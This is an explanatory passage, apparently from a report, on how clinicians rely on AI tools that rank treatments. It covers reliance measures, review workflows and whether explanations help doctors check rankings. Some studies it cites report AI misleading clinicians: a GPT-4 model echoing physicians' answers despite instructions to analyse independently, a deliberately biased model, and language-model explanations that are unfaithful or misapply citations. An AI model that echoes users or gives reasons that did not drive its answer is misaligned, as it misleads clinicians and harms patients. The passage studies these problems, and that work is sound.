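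If the estimate of 22 points is right, at least 22 in every 100 patients would have left with a different prescription if the list had been the other way round. A and B are nearly tied, so using the order to choose between them isn't unreasonable. The result doesn't show that the same doctors would prescribe drug D if it came first.

Whether a hospital may run these tests on real patients depends on what the patients could lose. Withholding the ranked list from clinicians is easiest to justify before a hospital adopts a tool, when nobody knows whether it improves care and patients without it receive the usual treatment. Once good evidence shows that the tool helps, withholding the list could harm patients. Safety warnings, such as drug allergy alerts, should stay visible throughout the tests.

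Swapping the order of two options is defensible if they are tied on everything that matters to the patient, not just on the score. Drugs A and B wouldn't qualify for a patient who hates injections. Doctors should know in advance that the order of near ties may be random, and an ethics committee should approve the plan. With those protections, the patient loses very little, because a two-point lead is too uncertain for a fixed order to give the doctor much information.

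Tests that deliberately insert errors into the AI's recommendations should use simulated consultations. With real patients, even if the pharmacy's software blocked every wrong order, a doctor might already have told the patient to expect that treatment. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) suggests using actors or virtual reality to recreate consultations without putting patients at risk.

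### When following the tool is right

A high switch rate, meaning that clinicians often change their decisions after using a tool, can reflect better decisions. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a tool based on clinical guidelines. When a tumour board changed its decision after using the tool, the new decision was better in 75% of cases.

An over-reliance rate means little without the under-reliance rate. A doctor who ignores every ranking will never follow a wrong one, so her over-reliance rate is a perfect zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sets out four possible outcomes when either the doctor or the tool, but not both, is right at first.

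| First judgement | Tool's advice | Doctor keeps her judgement | Doctor changes to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on these outcomes in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them:

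Relative self-reliance = right judgements kept ÷ cases where the doctor was right and the tool wrong

Relative AI reliance = wrong judgements corrected ÷ cases where the doctor was wrong and the tool right

In the seeded-error example, doctors kept 49 of their 70 correct judgements, so their relative self-reliance is 70%. Suppose they also judge 100 cases in which the top option is sound, and they start out wrong in 40 and correct 26 of those. Their relative AI reliance is then 65%, and their under-reliance is 35%.

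Adding the two measures together quickly shows whether doctors can distinguish good advice from bad. A doctor who always follows the tool scores 0% and 100%, one who never follows it scores 100% and 0%, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. All three total 100% because none responds to the quality of the advice. The doctors in the example total 135%. The dermatology physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues scored close to 65% on both measures, for a total of 129%, so they had some ability to tell when the model was wrong.

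Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. In several experiments, people working with an AI system did worse than the system alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers, which counts as over-reliance under that definition. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the system and the human were about equally likely to be right or one was clearly better.

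Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own judgement and the tool's advice, and follows either the judgement or the advice, depending on which has the better expected result. When the advice conflicts with her own judgement, a person over-relies if she follows it more often than this ideal user would, and under-relies if she follows it less often. The framework divides her losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

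Suppose 50% of patients would reach their blood sugar target if doctors always kept their first judgement, and 58% would if doctors always followed the tool. An ideal user, who combines the first judgement and the tool's advice well, would bring 66% of patients to target, 8 points more than always following the tool. If the ideal user had to follow the tool in disagreements exactly as often as the real doctors do, the figure would be 64%, compared with the 60% the real doctors achieve.

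Reliance loss = (66 − 64) ÷ 8 = 25%

Discrimination loss = (64 − 60) ÷ 8 = 50%

These doctors lose more by failing to recognise when the tool is wrong about a patient than by trusting it too much or too little overall. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would address only the smaller loss.

Measures of appropriate reliance are probably the best available way to tell whether people rely on a tool sensibly, but they don't measure independence. If a tool were better than the doctor for every patient, a doctor who always followed it without thinking would get a perfect score. Every such measure also needs a standard for the right choice. For treatments, this is usually an expert panel's opinion, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the drug she didn't take.

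### What clinicians say about themselves

Maslej and colleagues' experiment is a good reason not to rely on doctors' own reports of whether they trust the tool or feel in control, even though these would be much cheaper to collect. The experiment showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees in Canada notes about an invented patient with depression, along with summaries and treatment recommendations. Everyone saw the same material, but a random half believed it came from AI and the rest believed the patient's psychiatrist had written it. Some of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

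On a five-point scale, participants gave correct recommendations an average of 3.61 when they believed a psychiatrist had written them and 3.13 when they believed AI had, although the words were identical. They gave wrong recommendations 1.86 and 1.75 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that ran such a survey might conclude that its psychiatrists were sceptical of AI and good at recognising bad advice, and therefore unlikely to follow it.

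Maslej and colleagues measured only ratings, and they acknowledge that treatment decisions might have differed. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated the wrong recommendations as less useful but still made worse choices after seeing them. Confidence is no better a measure of independence. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists felt more confident with AI assistance, and higher confidence while using the AI was associated with heavier reliance on it.

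### Matching the measure to the meaning

If "the clinician decides" means that she has the authority to decide, a hospital hardly needs these measures. It can check whether the software lets her override the ranking, by making a final choice other than the top option, and whether anyone penalises her for doing so. One successful override shows that the system permits overrides, but an absence of overrides doesn't show that it forbids them.

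If independence means that a clinician would reject a poor option even if the tool ranked it first, the most direct test is to seed errors by putting poor options first in simulated cases. It helps to combine this with randomised withholding, which hides the list in randomly chosen real cases to show how much it changes choices in practice. The switch rate (how often clinicians change their first choice after seeing the list) and the weight of advice (how far they move towards the tool's recommendation) are weaker evidence, because both depend on a first judgement that the clinician might not otherwise have made. The rank effect covers only options that are nearly tied, and the agreement rate can't be used to test independence in this sense.

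If independence means that a clinician has her own reasons for a decision, counting her choices is not enough to measure it. She might reject an error planted in the ranking on a hunch, or switch to the top option because it reminded her of a trial she had forgotten. Her own explanations are useful if she writes down her reasons before she sees the ranking and, if she switches, names the fact that changed her mind. Researchers could then swap the ranks of two drugs in simulated cases and compare the explanations. Doctors who find good reasons for whichever drug is ranked first are getting those reasons from the ranking.

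## Which review workflows protect the clinician's own judgement?

A doctor may see the ranking before she has thought about the patient, after she has chosen a drug, or not at all. A hospital can often change whether and when she sees it without changing the model. That choice affects how strongly the ranking influences her and what evidence remains of her own thinking. The table shows five ways of using the hypothetical diabetes tool.

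| Workflow | What happens in the clinic | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| List at once | The ranking of A, B, C and D appears when the doctor opens the patient's record | The list and the final order |
| Deciding first | The doctor enters a drug, sees the ranking, then keeps or changes her choice | Her first judgement, the list and the final order |
| Comments on a draft | The doctor writes a plan, and the tool comments only if it detects a problem | The draft, any comment and the final order |
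| Withholding | The tool shows a ranking only when it is sure enough of it | The final order, and whether the doctor saw a ranking |
| Blind second review | A colleague chooses a drug from the patient's data, without seeing the ranking or the first doctor's choice | Two separate choices |

### Showing the list at once

Showing the ranked list immediately adds the least time and gives the doctor the advice while she is still forming a view. But it protects only her authority to decide, and the record can be used to measure little more than how often she agreed with the system.

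Some doctors will think for themselves whatever the workflow. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how clinicians responded to AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Some ignored them, some accepted part of the advice in every decision, some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and others weighed its parts separately. The final order wouldn't show which approach a doctor had taken.

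### Forcing people to think

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked out the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

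When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people with no AI. On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing reduced how often participants followed wrong advice from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not significantly change accuracy.

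The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another either, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait. *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites a study by Green and Chen in which people performed only marginally better overall when they made a provisional prediction before seeing the AI's. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing could worsen automation bias.

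### Deciding first, with doctors

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians in the United States to use a customised version of GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion on difficult written cases. Physicians in the second-opinion group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers.

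| | AI as first opinion | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The differences in score and time could both be due to chance. The second-opinion group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, so both groups apparently benefited from it. But the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to choosing a treatment.

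The trial measured accuracy rather than independence, and the researchers didn't plant errors. The model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so anything that moved them towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. A less accurate tool could reverse the result.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers influenced the model, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the model's diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of second-opinion cases, but in only 3% of first-opinion cases, where it hadn't seen any answers. A doctor may therefore mistake her own view, repeated by the model, for a second opinion. A hospital can prevent this by generating the ranking before the doctor enters her choice and keeping that choice out of the model's input.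 A regression model like Dennis and colleagues' doesn't have this problem, because the doctor's opinion isn't one of its inputs.

### Is a first judgement worth recording?

Of these workflows, recording a first judgement gives the clearest evidence of independent thought, because the doctor commits to a drug before the list can influence her. It also lets us calculate a switch rate. But there are three reasons to doubt its value.

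If the screen won't let a busy doctor continue until she enters her own choice, she may give a token answer. She might enter drug A for every patient because the tool often ranks it first, and she would then appear to have agreed with the tool independently. Everett and colleagues didn't report token answers, but six of the 43 physicians in their second-opinion group failed to follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. They did this in a paid session with a facilitator available and no patients waiting, so a hospital should expect more shortcuts, some of which may be visible in its logs.

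Doctors may also be reluctant to change what they have written, though there is little sign of this in the trial. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They stayed the same in most of the others, but 61 cases had started with a perfect score and couldn't improve. This reluctance might still explain part of the first-opinion group's 8.9-point advantage.

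The other explanation for that advantage is that early advice helps. A doctor who hears about an option at the start can ask the patient about it then, rather than having to reopen the discussion after settling on a plan. This matters more for a difficult diagnosis that the doctor might never have considered than for the diabetes tool, where she already knows the drug classes.

Recording a first judgement doesn't stop the doctor from deferring to the model afterwards. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still abandoned some correct answers when the model was wrong.

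Asking for a first judgement in a random sample of consultations seems better than asking in all of them. If the diabetes tool hid its list for one patient in ten until the doctor had entered a choice, the hospital could still measure how often doctors switched after seeing the list, and doctors would have less reason to get into the habit of giving token answers. The form should accept "A or B" so that an undecided doctor doesn't have to invent a preference. It could also ask for one reason. The extra time in Everett and colleagues' trial was about a minute per case, which would be an eighth of an eight-minute appointment.

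### Comments on the doctor's draft

Penda Health clinics in Kenya use AI Consult, a tool that reviews what the clinician has already written and doesn't rank treatments. Most of its users are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the notes so far to GPT-4o when the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or leave it as it is.

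Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The threshold for comments also mattered, because clinicians may start ignoring alerts if there are too many.

For the diabetes tool, this design could solve the problem of near ties. Suppose the tool shows a comment only when the doctor's drug is unsafe for the patient or at least five percentage points behind the best one. A doctor who drafts an order for B, which is two points behind A, would see no comment, so the ranking couldn't lead her to switch to A. If she drafted an order for D, which is 22 points behind, she would see a warning. The draft is also more likely to be genuine than a separate first judgement, because it is the order she intends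 to place.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the records and found 13% fewer treatment errors among its users (95% interval 7% to 18%). But the reviewers could judge only what clinicians wrote down, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

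Median consultation time was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 95% interval 1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, though a modest benefit to patients remains possible.

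Whether the tool protects independence depends partly on management. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. In response, Penda coached clinicians and told each one how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the group without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% (which could have been chance) to 13%.

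Managers had good reason to do this, since they had found the alerts generally sound. But an alert that a clinician rejects for a good reason counts against her just as an unread one does. One clinician complained that the tool gave her red alerts for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Under such a target, some clinicians will presumably change a sound plan to clear the alert. A better target would exclude alerts that the clinician had rejected with a stated reason.

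Without that pressure, clinicians in the 2026 trial felt free to disagree. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Comments on a draft can also catch what a clinician overlooks. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. But a clinician may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. Korom and colleagues describe a patient who received an unsuitable drug in the first trimester of pregnancy, and the tool hadn't suggested a safer one. The electronic prescribing experiment suggests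 that a green tick could make such mistakes harder to notice.

The drafts may also become less independent over time. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it and stayed roughly level in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians were learning, which is probably right, but a clinician who has learned what triggers an alert is no longer drafting without the tool's influence.

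Even so, commenting on drafts looks like the best of the five workflows for routine use in the diabetes clinic, because it interrupts doctors only when the ranking would give them a lot of new information.

### Withholding the ranking when the tool is unsure

Another way to limit a tool's influence is to have it show nothing when its advice is likely to be poor. Researchers call this selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefits by assuming that clinicians who see no prediction decide just as they would without AI.

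Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or a combination of them, and decided separately whether to treat each condition. They handled three cases alone and six with AI predictions. For a random half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

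The results below cover only the predictions that the AI would withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments. But clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, and about as many as when they saw the bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though every clinician in that group had first confirmed that it wasn't one.

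The test also favoured selective prediction, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real tool has to estimate when it is wrong, so it will show some bad predictions and withhold more good ones.

When a blood result is missing, the diabetes tool could withhold the score for one drug or hide the whole list. If it scored drugs A, B and C but left D blank, a doctor might take the blank as evidence against D. Hiding the whole list would avoid that comparison, but she might then put off adding any drug. In either case, the screen should show why a score is missing and what the tool needs to calculate it.

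Withholding the ranking when the tool is unsure protects the doctor's judgement only in those cases. Comparing doctors' choices with and without the ranking also won't show how much it influences them, because patients for whom the tool is unsure differ from other patients. Jabbour and colleagues don't report decision times, but clinicians in their study rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions.

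### A second clinician who hasn't seen the list

In a blind second review, a colleague receives the patient's data and chooses a drug herself. She must not see the AI's ranking or the first doctor's order, since she could anchor on either. The review protects the patient more than it protects the first doctor's judgement, because the first doctor may still have followed the ranking without thinking.

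Agweyu and colleagues used a similar procedure for research. Two family physicians independently judged whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure, without access to the tool's output. If they couldn't settle a disagreement by discussion, a third decided. But the panel judged outcomes after the event rather than choosing treatments while a patient waited.

If a second doctor chooses drug B where the first chose drug A, the ranking may have swayed the first doctor, or the two may simply differ, as doctors often do when two options are nearly tied. In Korom and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians rated whether the same visit contained a treatment error. Despite detailed training and examples, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To tell whether the ranking had an effect, the hospital would need to know how often its doctors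 disagree when neither has seen a ranking.

Having a second doctor review every patient is also the most time-consuming workflow. At five minutes each, reviewing 100 patients would take more than eight hours. Reviewing a random ten would take 50 minutes, which is enough for an occasional audit but leaves the other 90 patients without a second check. A hospital could reserve full review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the choice of chemotherapy.

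### Taking the order out of the list

A hospital that wants to show the list at once can still weaken the rank effect by changing the display. It has at least three options for the diabetes tool:

- An **unranked** display lists all four drugs with their predictions, in an order unrelated to the scores.
- A **grouped** display puts A and B together under a heading such as "highest predicted benefit", with C and D in lower groups.
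- A **tied** display keeps the ranking but gives A and B joint first place.

In an unranked list, alphabetical order would favour the same drug for every patient, so a random order is fairer, though doctors may find it slower to read. People may also mistake an unranked list for a ranked one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model ranked its diagnoses but was not instructed to rank its suggested next steps. To score the model, the researchers had to assume that the first three steps were its top recommendations, and a doctor in a hurry could easily assume the same.

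Grouping and tying still show that A and B are well ahead of D, which is the useful part of the ranking. The difficulty is deciding which drugs count as tied. Suppose the tool treats drugs within five points of each other as tied, and three drugs score 62%, 58% and 54%. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first is eight points ahead of the third. A simple fix is to compare every drug with the best one, which would put the first two in the top group and the third below them.

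The evidence for these displays is thin. Watson for Oncology grouped its treatments, but neither the studies of its agreement with doctors nor the trials by Everett, Jabbour, Agweyu and their colleagues compared grouped options with a ranked list. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment suggests that an unranked display would still influence doctors, since physicians who saw several options to consider were much more likely to choose one of them. Grouping A with B might therefore make the choice between those two fairer while still drawing doctors away from C. Drawing them away from C would be reasonable if the prediction for C is accurate, but not if the tool has left out something that matters to the patient.

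## Can clinicians check a ranking from the reasons it gives?

To tell whether a ranking is right, a doctor needs reasons she can check. Controlling when she sees the ranking may protect her judgement, but it doesn't give her those reasons. A tool can offer at least four kinds of reason, which expose different mistakes. The table shows them for drugs A and B, with invented details for a 78-year-old patient.

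| Kind of reason | What the screen might show | Wrong order it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind each option | A: 6,000 past patients, 90 of them over 75. B: 14,000 past patients, 2,100 of them over 75 | A is first because of very few patients like her |
| Rule that set the order | Highest predicted chance of reaching the target goes first. A 62%, B 60%, each give or take 5 points. Side effects not scored | A and B are nearly tied, or the score leaves out what she cares about |
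| Patient facts used or missing | Kidney function 71, measured 14 months ago. Weight missing | The tool used an old or wrong value |
| Explanation generated from the model | A ranks above B mainly because of her kidney function and age | The model relies on something that makes no medical sense |

Suppose the patient's kidney function has since fallen to 38, and the tool would put B first if it had the new figure. The doctor can catch this in seconds from the date beside the result. The ordering rule and the counts of past patients would look the same either way. The generated explanation might make the doctor think about the kidneys, but it doesn't give the value the tool used.

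A fault in the model itself is much harder to spot. Suppose doctors used to give A mostly to patients who were already eating well and exercising, so the model overestimates how well A works. Every fact about this patient is correct, the tool has followed its rule, and the factors in the explanation are sensible. A doctor who knows that the data come from ordinary practice rather than a randomised trial has reason to doubt the estimate, but she can't work out how much too high the 62% is.

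The patient facts and the rule used to rank the options look more useful than a generated explanation for catching a wrong ranking during a consultation, but researchers have mostly tested generated explanations.

### The experiments of 2023

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment on whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure and were 73% accurate before they saw any AI predictions. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

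The biased model's explanations pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The participants weren't radiologists, who might have learned more from explanations based on chest X-rays. But most clinicians who use a ranking tool won't be specialists in reading its explanations either.

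Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without it. When the suggestion came with a list of the patient facts that had influenced it most, the shift was 85 ml. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case either way, so they can't have spent long on the explanations. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. The experiment shows that explanations added no influence, but it can't show whether they helped doctors catch errors, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

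In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, also from 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues tested something closer to a ranking tool. They gave 24 intensive care clinicians sepsis cases in which the AI's advice differed from usual practice. One display of the advice was a bar chart of five treatments, ordered by predicted value and coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen each. Participants chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with any of the displays, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. They found cases harder with the ranked chart than with no AI, perhaps because the chart gave them more to consider or because they always saw it last.

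Their comments show how clinicians respond to the reasons they are given. One rejected the advice because he or she couldn't see why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors. Another gave up a plan to restart vasopressors partly because the chart showed that few clinicians had done so. Following colleagues in this way doesn't check whether the recommendation is right. Eleven of the 24 wanted to examine the patient further, for example by raising her legs to see whether extra fluid would help. That would have tested the recommendation, but it needed information that the tool didn't have.

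*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a more reassuring result from a simulated intensive care ward. Physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Eye tracking of half of the 38 physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. When a recommendation was unsafe, they didn't look more at the patient's chart or at the explanations, though one explanation described how far the recommended dose was ahead of the alternatives. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from what they already knew, which was possible because the researchers had made those doses extreme.

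### What newer studies add

Later studies mostly agree that explanations add little to clinicians' accuracy beyond the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. With explanations as well, it reached 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports that British clinicians seldom used the available explanations, though they often disregarded wrong advice.

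*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians missed the expert panel's dose by an average of 1.14 units when working alone, 1.01 when shown the tool's dose, and 0.89 when also shown explanations. The last improvement could be due to chance, but the clinicians' confidence clearly rose, from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. If the clinicians had been checking the reasons, the faulty ones should have made them more cautious.

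In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result for ranking tools. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format | Followed a wrong top answer | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points |
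| Ranked list of five, each with a short reason | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets radiologists see where the model went wrong, while a list of five looks complete and discourages them from thinking of anything else. Radiologists were about as likely to follow the short reasons when they were wrong as when they were correct.

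These figures call for caution because the model's errors differed between formats. Its top answer was wrong in seven cases with the ranked list but in only four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of those cases may have misled radiologists anyway. When the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

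Explanations may still help doctors judge how sure to be. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Written explanations from a language model didn't improve accuracy more than the prediction alone did. But physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, but this is weak evidence of resilience, because unaided they had named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases and so had little accuracy to lose.

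### Reasons from an AI that looks things up

Agentic AI can search the literature or run a calculator. If it displays those steps, a doctor can check sources and calculations that come from outside the model. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with and without such tools on 315 cases from sources such as medical exams and textbooks. Three physicians each reviewed a share of the cases and ranked the answers from both versions and an older model.

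The study counts it as over-reliance when a physician ranks a wrong answer first, and as aversion when a physician ranks a right answer lower than first. Physicians over-relied on 23.9% of the agentic version's wrong answers and 27.4% of the non-agentic version's. They showed aversion to 4.6% of the agentic version's right answers and 52.9% of the non-agentic version's.

The gap in aversion is less impressive than it looks. Physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one still counted as a case of aversion. Much of the 52.9% may therefore reflect a preference for the agentic version when both were right. The physicians made no treatment decisions, and the rates don't show how often they would have adopted the advice.

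Physicians preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Its final answer was right in only about 110 of the 315, so in at least 155 cases the reasoning they preferred led to a wrong answer. The visible sources evidently didn't expose most of the errors, though physicians can prefer one line of reasoning to another without finding it sound, and newer models would make fewer mistakes.

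### When checking is harder than deciding

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This theory fits many of these results. If checking a ranking takes a doctor longer than choosing a drug herself, she has little reason to check it and will probably either trust it or ignore it.

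Clinicians can easily check a ranking from its reasons when the tool matches patients to a guideline. Suppose it puts treatment B above treatment A because the guideline advises against A when kidney function is below 45, and the patient's is 38. The doctor can compare the two numbers and open the relevant paragraph, which is much quicker than searching the whole guideline. She has then verified that the tool applied the rule correctly, though not that the rule is a good one.

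A statistical model's ranking is harder to check. The screen might show that the patient's age added three points to the prediction for treatment A, but the doctor can't confirm that three is the right number without the records of thousands of patients and the time to analyse them. She can check the inputs and, if the model is a simple regression, redo the sum, but neither check would reveal a badly estimated weight.

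Explanations of complex models may also fail to reveal the models' errors. Doctors found that some of the original explanations from He and colleagues' insulin tool contradicted medical knowledge, so the researchers constrained the explanations to agree with it. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the constraints changed the explanations, not the model that recommended the doses. If that model had learned something medically wrong, the improved explanations could hide it.

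The time it takes to check a language model's reasons depends on what it writes. "The guideline prefers A for patients with heart failure" takes a minute to check if a link opens the right passage. Ten such claims would take ten minutes, longer than an eight-minute appointment, and checking them all still wouldn't reveal a reason to prefer B that the model had left out.

Fok's argument is a little too strong if it means that a doctor must be able to verify the whole answer, because she needs only one failed check to reject a ranking. The date of a kidney test, for example, can give her good reason to doubt that treatment A belongs above treatment B, although it can't prove that A does. So easy checks are worth having even if she could never reproduce the model's predictions.

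### Three problems with a language model's reasons

A real citation may not support the claim attached to it. In Yan and colleagues' study, physicians rejected the agentic version's reasoning in 50 cases, and in 15 of those the model had found relevant literature but misapplied it. For example, a trial of drug A in 50-year-olds is poor support for giving it to a 78-year-old woman. A doctor can discover such a mismatch by opening the source, but a screen full of references may make that seem unnecessary.

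The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model produced the ranking. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment. One model made the diagnosis from a photograph, and a separate language model wrote the reasons for it. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the second gave reasons that fit melanoma, such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This setup differs somewhat from a language model explaining its own ranking, but that explanation may also be unfaithful, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

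A maker can test whether the stated reasons are the real ones by changing the facts of a case. If the model writes that option A ranks first because of the patient's kidney function, the maker can change that value and run the case again. If the order stays the same even after large changes, that suggests kidney function wasn't the reason. The maker should also change facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the patient's insurance, and see whether the order changes when it shouldn't.

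The order may also depend on how someone words the request. In Spitzer and colleagues' 20 cases, GPT-4's top answer was right 13 times when it was prompted for a ranked list, 15 times with a standard prompt and 16 times when it was prompted to reason step by step. At least three top answers must have differed between the list and the step-by-step version. Those prompts called for different kinds of output, so a small change of wording might matter less, and some of the variation could be random. But a doctor who sees one list can't tell whether another phrasing would have reversed it. A tool could run the same patient's case through 20 rewordings and report, for example, that treatment A came first in 11 and B in 9. She would learn more from that than from a fluent paragraph in favour of A.

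### Is a summary of method and data enough?

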